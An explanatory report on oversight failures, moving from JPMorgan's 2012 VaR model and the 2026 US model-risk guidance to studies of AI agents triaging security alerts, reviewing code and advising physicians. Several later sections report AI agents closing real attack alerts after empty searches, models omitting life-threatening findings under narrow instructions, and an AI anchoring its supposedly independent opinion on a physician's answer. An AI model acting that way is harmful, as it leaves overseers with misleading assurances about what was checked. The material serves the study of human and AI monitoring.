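JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. It held a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. The bank had started the portfolio as protection against a downturn. According to a March 2013 report by the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the portfolio's net size grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion three months later, although the traders were supposed to be making it less risky. Closing the positions would have been expensive, so they added new ones meant to offset the old.

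In mid-January 2012 the office exceeded its VaR limit of $95 million and pushed the whole bank above the bank-wide limit of $125 million for four days. The chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and the chief risk officer approved a higher limit until the end of the month. Emails that the Senate investigators obtained show staff telling senior managers during the breach that a new model would soon lower the VaR.

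The new model went into use at the end of January. It lowered the office's VaR from $132 million to $66 million on the same positions, which ended the breach.

Some of the fall in VaR came from an error in a spreadsheet formula. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reported that the bank itself had blamed the loss partly on this error. According to the bank's task force report, the spreadsheet measured how much a rate had changed by subtracting the old rate from the new one and dividing by their sum, when it should have divided by their average. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the correct calculation is 10/105, or 9.5%, but the spreadsheet would give 10/210, or 4.8%. Because the sum is always twice the average, the error halved every change that went through the formula and made the market look half as volatile as it was.

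VaR rises roughly in proportion to volatility, so this formula would have lowered the office's VaR. But it may not account for the entire halving, because the new model also used a different method from the old one.

The task force found other weaknesses in how the bank had built the model. Staff copied and pasted data by hand between spreadsheets. The model's developer had never built a VaR model before and had asked for more help than he got. The bank's model reviewers knew about the manual work and approved the model anyway, on the understanding that the office would automate it.

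Other measures still pointed to danger. The office had separate limits on how much it could lose from a slight shift in the market's view of corporate credit, and it exceeded them for months. The Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and warning levels in the first four months of 2012. Another measure estimated the annual loss that the portfolio should exceed only once in a thousand years. At the end of February that estimate was $6.3 billion, and a senior risk officer in the investment office wrote that the numbers looked like "garbage".

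The portfolio went on to lose at least $6.2 billion. That loss was close to the measure's figure largely by coincidence, since the measure described an extreme case and was not a forecast. But the measure had roughly tripled from its January value in a few weeks, and someone should have found out why before dismissing it.

The head of the office ordered the traders to stop on 23 March. In April, after newspapers reported the size of the positions, Dimon called the affair "a complete tempest in a teapot". In its results that month, the bank reported that the office's average VaR for the first quarter was $67 million. On 10 May the bank went back to the old model and corrected the average to $129 million. It announced a loss of about $2 billion the same day, according to an order by the SEC, the American securities regulator. In the quarterly report filed with the announcement, the bank stated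 that its controls over disclosures to investors were effective. The losses grew over the following months as the bank tried to reduce the position.

A correct VaR would not have predicted the loss. The usual rule of thumb for a longer period is to multiply the daily VaR by the square root of the number of days. Over the 63 trading days of a quarter, $129 million becomes about $1 billion, far less than the bank lost. But the old model's figure was above the limit, so keeping that model would have forced the traders to make the case for permission again in February, when the position was much smaller than it became. This might still not have prevented the loss, because senior managers had already said yes once and might have done so again.

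### Who believed the number

One interpretation of these events is that people at the bank trusted a wrong number. That would be over-reliance, and also a commission error, because other measures contradicted the number. The other is that the people who ran the position wanted a lower number so that they could keep the position, and that their own beliefs about the risk had little to do with the model.

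The timing supports the second reading, since the new model arrived within two weeks of the breach and the office had pressed the reviewers to hurry. The office's uneven scepticism also supports it. Staff argued that the old model exaggerated the risk, and a risk officer dismissed the $6.3 billion estimate almost immediately. Yet the office accepted the new model's result when it halved the VaR of an unchanged portfolio, a change at least as odd as that estimate. People who simply trusted models too much would also have been alarmed by the bad numbers.

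Some evidence also supports an innocent explanation. The office had begun work on the new model in 2011, before the breach, because new international rules on bank capital were coming. Dividing by a sum instead of an average is an easy mistake, and neither investigation showed that anyone had made it on purpose. American prosecutors charged two traders with hiding losses by valuing the positions too favourably, but dropped the case in 2017.

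Both readings are probably true of different people. The traders and their immediate managers knew the positions well and had an obvious reason to want a lower VaR. Senior managers saw a summary in which the office was back under its limit, which probably reassured them. A number that suits one person can create a false sense of security in someone else who doesn't know how much the first person wanted it.

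Training can help senior managers who do not know what VaR leaves out, because they may then start to ask how large the losses could be. It does not help with traders who want to keep a position, since they already know what VaR leaves out, so someone else needs the authority to refuse them.

### Effective challenge

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, jointly published *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), also known as SR 11-7, nine months before JPMorgan adopted the model. Its guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get them corrected. The supervisors wrote that this depends on incentives, competence and influence.

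Above all, JPMorgan's risk managers seem to have lacked influence. CFO, a magazine for finance directors, reported the task force's finding that some risk managers in the investment office did not feel independent enough to challenge its practices. The office had a risk committee that met infrequently and a new chief risk officer who was still learning the job while the traders were building the position. A risk committee had approved the VaR model, so on paper the model had been challenged.

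The 2011 guidance called for banks to validate each model, or check that it works as intended. People with no stake in the result would normally do this, and the bank would review each model at least once a year. Validation applied to a model's inputs and processing as well as its results, so it should have covered the formula in the spreadsheet. The Federal Reserve added that validation is especially important in calm periods, when risk estimates can become too optimistic. This is a sensible precaution, because a calm year produces low VaR figures and few reasons to doubt them.

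Validators also compare a model's outputs with what later happened, which supervisors call outcomes analysis. For VaR, they count the days on which losses exceeded the figure. Losses should exceed a sound 95% VaR on about 12 or 13 days in a year of 250 trading days. If the model understates volatility by half, and daily gains and losses follow a normal distribution, losses will exceed the figure on about 51 days a year, or one in five. Even a single month should have about four such days instead of one.

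Banks can check their risk models much more easily than the police can, because they can compare the VaR with actual losses every trading day. But this test works only if the bank measures its losses honestly. At JPMorgan, the traders valued their own positions, and Senate investigators found that by mid-March these valuations were more than $400 million above the midpoint of market prices. Understated losses make a faulty VaR look accurate. Anyone checking a model against outcomes therefore needs outcome data that the model's users don't control.

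Counting bad days doesn't measure how bad they could get, either. The imaginary position that loses $50 million on one day in a hundred would pass this test easily.

The 2011 guidance also recommended comparing a model's results with those of alternatives. JPMorgan could compare its new model with the one it was replacing, and everyone involved knew that the new figure was half the old one. The difference was a warning, but the staff treated it as good news. The OCC also received notice of the breach and of the expected fall in VaR, and the Senate investigators criticised it for not asking questions at the time.

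### The lighter guidance of 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, withdrew the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced it. The new guidance is shorter and leaves more to each bank's judgment.

| | 2011 guidance (SR 11-7) | 2026 guidance (SR 26-2) |
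|---|---|---|
| Banks concerned | All that the Federal Reserve supervises, allowing for size and use of models | Mainly those with assets above $30 billion |
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods that turn data into estimates | Complex ones only, without simple spreadsheet arithmetic |
| Effective challenge | Incentives, competence and influence | Expertise, independence and standing in the organisation |
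| Who validates | Generally staff who neither build nor use the model | Rigour matters more than organisational structure |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its purpose |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Out of scope |

The exclusion of spreadsheet arithmetic probably wouldn't have exempted JPMorgan's model, even though a spreadsheet formula played a part in the loss, because a VaR calculation applies statistical theory to market data even when it runs in a spreadsheet. A bank might still overlook a small spreadsheet that feeds a larger model.

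The agencies also state that the new guidance is not enforceable and that supervisors will not criticize a bank for failing to follow it. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) words this slightly differently, saying that non-compliance "alone" will not lead to criticism. Supervisors can still act against unsafe practices that result from badly managed models. The 2011 guidance was not law either, but it described "supervisory expectations", and banks spent heavily on meeting them.

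Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, gives the main argument for the change. Industry feedback and comments from the OCC indicated that people were applying the old guidance more rigidly than intended, especially at small community banks. The OCC had already told those banks in 2025 that they didn't have to validate their models every year. If a bank's experts review unimportant models every year, they have less time for the few that could ruin the bank. Under the new approach, a bank is supposed to give most attention to models that affect large portfolios or control financial risk, and the investment office's VaR model did both.

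JPMorgan's loss offers some support for this view. The stricter guidance was in force and the bank had reviewers and a committee, yet the model passed. More detailed instructions might only have produced more paperwork and the same decision.

However, much of the detail that the agencies removed concerned the things that went wrong at JPMorgan. Orrick lists discussions of VaR back-testing, checking computer code and separating validators' reporting lines from those of developers. The Federal Reserve pointed out in 2011 that some of its capital rules contained their own validation requirements, so banks won't simply stop back-testing their VaR. The validators' independence is harder to replace. A risk manager who objected to a profitable desk's model could once say that supervisors expected the bank to listen, but the desk can now reply that supervisors have promised not to criticise the bank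 if it doesn't.

The agencies also accept that an "urgent business need" may lead a bank to use a model before validating it. They ask for extra caution in such cases, including limits on the model's use. But a trading desk that has just exceeded its VaR limit will nearly always consider its need for a new model urgent.

It is too early to tell whether the lighter guidance leads to more mistakes. Easing it for small banks seems justified, since their models can do limited damage. The case is weaker for the largest banks, because a yearly independent review costs very little compared with a $6 billion loss, and reviewers need as much authority as they can get.

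The treatment of AI may matter more. The guidance still applies to conventional machine-learning models, such as one that scores loan applications. It leaves out generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks in several steps with little supervision, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks are expected to decide how to control these systems through their own risk management. If an analyst asks a language model to rate a borrower's risk from 1 to 10, the rating could easily influence a loan in the same way as a statistical score, but the guidance covers only the statistical score. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, legally requires human oversight of some systems.

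The exclusion might be temporary. In the OCC bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies said they planned to request information "in the near future" on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic systems. Such a request invites comments but creates no duties by itself. A week later, Orrick was still advising banks to watch for it.

### When many banks use the same model

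JPMorgan's faulty spreadsheet affected one bank, and other firms made money on the opposite side of its trades. If many banks had used the same model, they would all have underestimated the same risk at the same time.

Suppose ten banks each use a model with a 5% chance of missing a serious danger in a given year. If the models fail independently, there is about a 40% chance that at least one bank will miss a danger, but only about a one in ten trillion chance that all ten will. If all ten use the same model, there is a 5% chance that they will all miss a danger together. The average number of banks in trouble is the same in both cases, half a bank a year. But the shared model is much more dangerous to the financial system, because a failing bank can usually find a buyer or a lender among the others, unless they are all failing too.

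No bank would see this in its own figures. Each would validate the model, find the same 5% chance of failure and reasonably conclude that its risk had not changed. Real models fall between the two extremes, since even competing suppliers tend to train their models on similar data.

Shared models can also lead banks to sell at the same time. When markets become volatile, VaR rises at every bank that uses it, even if their holdings haven't changed. Banks that exceed their limits then sell, which lowers prices and makes the market more volatile, so VaR rises again. This can happen even when every bank follows its own risk rules correctly. AI systems that read the same news and recommend the same trades could produce a similar spiral, perhaps faster.

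Financial authorities have also raised this concern. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that weaknesses common to widely used AI models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks and misprice credit. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators and central banks from the major economies, highlighted firms' dependence on a few AI suppliers and reported that authorities were at an early stage of monitoring it. The British parliament's Treasury Committee called in January 2026 for stress tests designed around AI. These warnings are based mainly on reasoning about what could happen, and the likelihood is hard to estimate without knowing how many firms use which models for which decisions.

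Sharing a model also has advantages. One supplier with good data may build a better model than ten banks could separately, and outside experts can examine one model more thoroughly than ten. Ten poor models that fail at different times would protect the system as a whole, but more individual banks would fail.

By sharing models, banks lose the chance to check one against another. If a bank compares its supplier's estimate with one from a second product built on the same underlying language model, the two may agree because both products make the same mistake. People can find this agreement persuasive, as some of the teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* did.

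In their 2026 guidance, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies ask a bank to consider its models together as well as individually, because several may rely on the same assumptions, data or methods and fail at the same time. This request covers only the models inside one bank. A bank can't always tell what its model has in common with a competitor's, because suppliers may keep their code and training data secret.

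A supervisor is better placed to find out, because it can ask every bank what it uses. Large banks commonly keep an inventory of their models, which the agencies describe as a normal part of managing them. Comparing those inventories would show where many banks depend on one product. The comparison might show very little about generative AI, since a bank following the 2026 guidance need not include such systems in its inventory.

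## AI screening of more alerts and code than people can read

JPMorgan's risk managers had a handful of figures to check each day, whereas a large organisation's security team may receive 100,000 alerts a day. Some software companies now produce code faster than their engineers can read it. AI systems increasingly select which alerts and code people look at. When a system wrongly clears something, it goes unread along with thousands of items that were cleared correctly.

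### How an alert gets closed

Computers on a company's network record logins, file changes, web requests and other activity. Detection rules search these records for suspicious patterns and raise an alert for each match. In a security operations centre, first-line analysts either close each alert or escalate it to colleagues who investigate further.

Hardly any alerts come from successful attacks. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites measurements from a working centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. About 0.01%, or roughly 2 to 13 a day, came from successful attacks. Another 27% came from failed attempts, and 49% were correct matches on activity with a legitimate business reason.

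An AI agent can take over the first-line review of security alerts. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that start from one alert, search the surrounding logs for related activity, and then close the alert or escalate it. The analyst sees the escalated alerts, often with a written explanation. A closed alert may get no further review, and the analyst may see it only as part of the day's total.

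Suppose a security centre receives 10,000 alerts a day, of which 10 are real attacks. An AI system passes on 500 alerts, including 9 of the real attacks, and clears the other 9,500, including 1 real attack. At five minutes per alert, reading all 10,000 would take over 100 analysts, while five or six can read the 500. The alerts they read include nine real attacks a day, compared with an average of one every two days if they read 500 alerts picked at random.

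That is a strong case for using the system. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, defines an "uninvestigated rate" for alerts on which nobody ever makes a decision. This rate would usually be higher at a centre that refused to let AI close alerts. But a manager would probably worry about 9,500 unread alerts and see 9,500 cleared ones as finished work.

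The analysts who read the 500 can't catch the attack that the system cleared, and they may wrongly dismiss others. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) illustrates this with a model based on assumed numbers, in which analysts recognise 90% of the real attacks they review. Increasing the share of flagged alerts they review from 12% to 100% cuts the false-alarm rate from 12.6% to 0.7%, but it also cuts detection from 97.1% to 88.5%. At that 90% rate, analysts would dismiss about one of the nine real alerts in the invented example.

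A team tired of false alarms can also narrow the detection rule by adding an exclusion. *The Exclusion Ratchet* points out that this change is permanent, whereas closing an alert affects only that alert. An attack that fits the exclusion then raises no alert, so nobody will find it by rechecking closed alerts.

### How often AI agents miss attacks

Tsegai and colleagues tested AI agents by replaying four days of recorded network activity and giving the agents 1,247 alerts, 225 of them related to a staged attack. They compared five common ways of organising an agent's work, using the same language model for each. The best missed 40% of the attack alerts, and the worst missed 70%.

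The 40% figure may not hold for other models. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 classified 100 test alerts, half of them real, with 98% accuracy. In a second set, it caught four of the five real alerts, but with so few cases, its true catch rate could be anywhere from under 30% to nearly 100%.

The 40% shouldn't be applied to a working centre either. In Tsegai and colleagues' sample, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two detection rules that produced no harmless alerts. Anyone who knew this beforehand could have caught 98% of the attack alerts, with no false alarms, by escalating everything from those two rules. Most of the alerts also recorded the same campaign scanning web servers, so an agent that dismissed half of them might still have exposed the attacker.

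The study is more useful for showing how the agents went wrong. They often treated an empty search as evidence of safety. When an agent's searches returned no records, four of the five approaches closed at least 88% of the attack alerts, although an empty result may only mean the agent searched in the wrong place. Four of the five also gathered fewer records before closing an alert than before escalating one, even though closing an alert ends the inquiry.

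### What checking a sample can show

Suppose the centre in the example asks an analyst to recheck 95 of the 9,500 cleared alerts every day, chosen at random. At five minutes each, the rechecks take a full day. The chance that the day's one miss is among them is 95 in 9,500, or 1%. In a year, she would find three or four of the 365 misses.

Random checks are therefore a poor way to catch misses, but they can measure how common misses are. If a fraction *p* of cleared alerts are misses, the chance of checking *n* alerts and finding none is

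(1 − *p*)^*n*

To be 95% confident that misses are rarer than *p*, the analyst needs enough checks without a miss to bring this chance down to 5%. For small *p*, that takes about 3/*p* checks, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that misses are rarer than 1 in 10,000, the analyst needs about 30,000 checks without a miss, which takes more than ten months at 95 a day.

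Even after ten months, the team would know only that the system misses fewer than about one attack a day, since a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 across 9,500 cleared alerts a day is 0.95. To show that it misses fewer than one a month, they would need to check about 855,000 cleared alerts without finding a miss, which is every alert the system clears in 90 days. The calculation also assumes that the analyst recognises every miss she opens, and that neither the system nor its attackers change while she is checking. Attackers do change, so some of the evidence would be out of date before she finished collecting it.

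She can improve her odds by focusing on the cleared alerts most likely to be misses. Suppose 475 of them have some warning sign, such as involving an administrator's account or having been closed by the agent after an empty search. If 60% of misses fall in this group, checking 95 of the 475 gives her a 12% chance of finding the day's miss instead of 1%. But these checks tell her nothing about the other 9,025 alerts, which contain the remaining 40% of misses, so she should also spend some time on random checks.

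Planted test cases are more efficient still. The team adds simulated attacks to the stream and counts how many the system passes on to human reviewers. In the example, the system misses one real attack in ten, but this is hard to see because real attacks are rare among the cleared alerts. At that miss rate, it would have only a 4% chance of catching 30 planted attacks in a row, so 30 would probably expose the problem. If it caught all of 300 planted attacks, the rule of three would put its miss rate for attacks of that kind below 1%.

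The same rule limits what developers can claim. *REFINE* (2026) sets out a design for AI triage and rightly requires it to catch every real threat, because a missed threat means an undetected intrusion, while a false alarm that isn't closed stays in the queue. But a system that catches all 50 threats in a test set could still miss up to 6% of similar threats in use.

Teams can also plant misses to test whether analysts still question the system's output. An opinion article on the Italian trade site Cybersecurity360 recommends this but offers no data on how well it works. In either use, people can plant only the attacks they have thought of.

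### New threats and narrow instructions

A system that learns from past cases scores a new one by how closely it resembles them. If attackers invent a technique that looks like ordinary activity in every feature the system uses, it will get an ordinary score. Tsegai and colleagues note that automated triage can get worse when attack behaviour is new or when harmless activity resembles an attack. It is hard to say how much new attacks worsen it, because no test set contains attacks that nobody has seen yet.

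Some systems learn from analysts' decisions. *CORTEX* (2025) describes AACT, which imitates analysts to close harmless alerts automatically and reportedly reduces workloads with few misses. If developers also use analysts' decisions as the right answers when they test such a system, they will count it as correct when it closes an alert about an attack that analysts habitually dismissed.

Large language models are trained on text about far more kinds of danger than any one centre has recorded, so they may cope better with unfamiliar ones. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) studies a different weakness of these models, using radiology. The inattentional gap is named after inattentional blindness in people. In a well-known experiment, 83% of radiologists searching a chest scan for nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla that researchers had added to it.

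Shin wrote 64 short descriptions of chest scans. Each mentioned a lung nodule and also something life-threatening, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. When he asked four models to report all clinically significant findings, they reported the dangerous one almost every time. When he asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o reported the danger in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. Shin calls the difference the inattentional gap:

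gap = report rate under an open instruction − report rate under a narrow one

The gap includes only cases in which the model reported the danger under the open instruction, so it excludes dangers the model could not recognise. The models completed the requested nodule work-up 91% of the time, so a test that scored only that work-up would have rated them highly.

Under a third instruction, to report the nodule and mention nothing else, all four models left out every danger. That result is less interesting because the models were following the instruction. Shin replies that people in the gorilla experiments were also following an instruction. The comparison is fair, but a request for a detailed work-up doesn't forbid mentioning other findings, so the omissions under that request are more troubling.

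Larger or newer models were not reliably better. On 24 of the scenarios, GPT-5 never reported the danger under either narrow instruction, although it gave few usable answers to the work-up request. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported it in at most 9% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 reported it in 83% to 96%, even when the instruction was to mention nothing else.

The scenarios were short texts built from templates, and two of the tested models, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, also judged the answers. The effect was weaker in a set of driving scenarios, where the hazards were more obvious, and Shin did not test security alerts. But an agent deciding whether one login alert is a false alarm has a similarly narrow task, and it might answer correctly but omit signs of a separate intrusion in the same logs. A centre could check for this by rerunning some closed alerts with an open instruction and comparing the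 answers.

### People overseeing a coding agent

AI agents now write whole pieces of software from a short request, and a person is supposed to check the result. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people do this. Thirty-six participants, mostly intermediate programmers, each completed six short Python programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it failed an automatic check, with a comment that pointed out the problem. In the other two, it contained a silent defect, which broke one of the written requirements but passed the check. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functions.

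Participants left 43 of the 71 silent defects uncorrected in the code they submitted. In 34 of those 43 cases (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed one, so a manager could not have used their confidence to decide which work to recheck.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory test, but in 23 cases this was generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to "check" its work. In one task, the agent's code for a running bill ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed the error, because the balance should have been zero. In 35 cases participants produced evidence that could have revealed the defect, and in five of those they looked at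 it without realising what it meant.

An obvious failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If it holds, people who use a very reliable agent will see few failures that remind them to stay alert.

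The study shows that people can check an agent's work, feel sure of it and still miss the defect. How often they miss defects overall depends heavily on which ones the researchers chose, since participants fixed 8% of the defects in one task and 75% in another. At least one participant said that the tasks felt low-stakes and didn't seem worth much effort. The study also doesn't show that the agent made the finished software worse, because people make mistakes in their own code too and no group wrote the code without an agent.

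### Twice the output and a flat revert rate

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict this. It analysed 196,212 pull requests at a medium-sized software firm. Pull requests are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before the firm adopts them. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer told his engineers to double their output within a year by using AI.

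| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a human reviewer's written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that people approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The fall in human review was almost entirely in reviews with a written comment, which are the most likely to have involved careful reading. Yet the revert rate, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change, stayed flat or fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the weeks after an AI-written change.

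A flat revert rate is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If the AI had been producing many changes that broke the product, engineers would have noticed and reversed them. But a revert requires several things to happen:

revert rate = share of changes with a defect × share of defects noticed × share of noticed defects that engineers reverse

Suppose 4% of changes have a defect, engineers notice half of the defects, and they reverse half of those they notice. The revert rate is then 1%. If 8% of changes have a defect but engineers notice only a quarter of the defects, the revert rate is still 1%. Nothing in the study suggests this happened, but the revert rate alone can't rule it out. A defect like the ignored refunds might go unnoticed for months, and engineers might then correct it with a new change instead of reversing the old one. He and colleagues acknowledge that their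 measures miss defects, incidents and maintenance problems.

A flat rate also hides growth in the number of bad changes. If a firm makes three times as many changes and the same share are bad, it has three times as many bad changes to deal with. That total may matter more to the software's users than the share.

The two studies are compatible because Dissanayake and colleagues planted defects that were hard to notice, while He and colleagues counted problems that somebody had noticed. The firm could find out whether unnoticed defects increased by having experienced engineers closely review a random sample of old and new changes, without telling them which were which.

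It is unclear how typical the firm is. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor. Review was much rarer for "fleet operators", apparently people who run many coding agents at once. Their rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, or to about 40% in projects active throughout.

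Some people give AI-written code extra attention. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for code written by people. It also cites a finding that many AI-written pull requests get no review, so this attention may be very uneven.

### Whether a second AI can do the checking

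Another AI might be able to read the alerts and code that people can't get to. At the firm that He and colleagues studied, AI already reviewed 84% of pull requests. So far, how well this works depends on how separate the checker is from the system it checks.

An agent that reviews its own work may make it worse. Tsegai and colleagues tested one approach in which the agent reconsidered each decision before finishing. This corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong. In another approach, the agent wrote and answered its own checking questions, which corrected 25 decisions but made 132 right ones wrong. The agents often reinterpreted evidence they already had instead of looking for more.

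Tsegai and colleagues then built a system called AIDA, in which one agent proposes a decision and another independently looks for objections. A third agent judges between them, requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it, and can order further searches. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. Since 18% of the sample was attack-related, only about a dozen of the alerts sent to analysts were false alarms. The researchers designed AIDA after studying other agents' errors on the same 1,247 alerts, so it may perform worse on other alerts.

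Shin also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 check GPT-4o mini's narrow reports against the original descriptions and flag any critical finding the reports had left out. Sonnet flagged the missing danger in all 24 scenarios and raised three false alerts on 24 similar scenarios with no hidden danger. It had omitted about half of the dangers when its own task was narrow, so the open-ended instruction probably helped more than the choice of model.

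AI models that check code can also rely too much on other tools. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) studied models that audit code for security flaws with the help of another tool's findings. Most of the models accepted the tool's assurances that code was safe more readily than its warnings. When the assurances were wrong, several models caught fewer real flaws. Instructing the models to be more careful did not reliably help. Verifying the tool's claims in a separate step before the audit raised one model's accuracy by 12 percentage points when the assurances were false, but a second model showed no significant gain.

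Adding more agents doesn't guarantee that any of them will act on a warning. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed tasks by teams of AI agents. In 72% of them, evidence against the error had appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An AI annotated the tasks, and the sample contained only failures, so the study can't show how often agents catch each other's errors in time. AI may also fail to help code reviewers find serious problems. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that reviewers with AI help reported more minor problems but no more of the serious ones.

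False alerts are the main practical obstacle when harms are rare. If a second AI reread the 9,500 cleared alerts in the invented example and raised false alerts at the rate in Shin's test, it would send nearly 1,200 a day back to the analysts to recover one real attack, more than tripling their queue.

A checker that wrongly flagged 1% of the cleared alerts would send back about 95 a day, which is as many as one analyst can read. If it also caught half of the first system's misses, she would have a 50% chance of finding that day's miss, compared with 1% if she read a random sample. She would still need to check some alerts at random, because the checker would never send her an attack that both systems had missed.

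## Tests of ways to make people check AI output

A second AI can reduce the number of items that people have to read, but someone still has to judge the rest. Researchers have tried several ways of making people judge them more carefully. Some reduce the number of wrong outputs people accept, but they usually take more time and can also make people reject more correct advice.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

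One remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the system's. An officer who has already judged a woman to be in danger will notice if the system rates her risk as "low". If he sees the rating first, he may never form his own view. Psychologists call such a step a cognitive forcing function because it interrupts quick, habitual thinking. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" serve the same purpose.

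In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways to make people check AI advice. They showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its advice and an explanation immediately. Others saw the advice only after giving an answer they could then revise, after waiting 30 seconds, or after clicking a button.

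| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | no advice | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to pause helped when the AI was wrong about a meal, but people with no AI still did much better on those meals. The three forcing designs worked about equally well, so the experiment supports interrupting people in some way, but it doesn't show that making them decide before they see the AI's answer works better than the other two designs.

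Participants did better when the AI was wrong, but their overall performance didn't improve, so they must have lost most of that gain when the AI was right. By a rough calculation from the table, their success rate when it was right fell from about 72% to 67%. If those figures held elsewhere and all errors mattered equally, forcing would do more harm than good with any AI that was wrong less than about a fifth of the time. The drop is small enough to be chance, but people who resist more bad advice would probably resist some good advice too. A hospital might accept that tradeoff if a missed danger is far worse than a needless test.

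Participants also found the forcing designs more complex. Only people who enjoy mental effort became significantly better at choosing the whole replacement when the AI was wrong, although both they and the other participants got better at spotting the ingredient to remove.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues' 2026 trial, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested the effect of answering before or after the AI on 70 American physicians. The physicians worked through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Twenty-seven saw the AI's diagnoses before giving their own, and 43 answered first. In both groups the AI then compared the two sets of answers and criticised each diagnosis.

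Physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 85%. Those who saw it second scored 75% before consulting it and 82% after. The 3-point gap between the groups' final scores was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), but the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

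Deciding before consulting the AI did not help in this trial and may have hurt. The AI alone averaged 87%, so a physician who disagreed with it would usually have scored higher by deferring to it. Because the trial tested average performance with a strong adviser, it can't show which order better protects against the AI's errors. Those errors did occur. Among physicians who answered first, consulting the AI lowered the score for diagnosis and next steps in 12 cases and raised it in 52.

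The trial also exposed a flaw in having physicians go first, because the AI could read their answers before producing its own supposedly independent list. In a sample of 58 cases, that list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. Everett and colleagues interpret this as the AI anchoring on the physician. A second opinion shaped by the first does little to confirm it, yet 97% of the physicians who went first agreed that seeing the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their diagnoses. Hiding the physician's answer until the AI has given its own should be a simple way to prevent this.

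### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Explanations meant to help people spot an AI's faulty reasoning have failed to do so in many experiments. Sometimes they have made people follow wrong advice more often, perhaps because people take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue instead that checking the explanations in those experiments took about as much effort as doing the task unaided, so people sensibly didn't check them.

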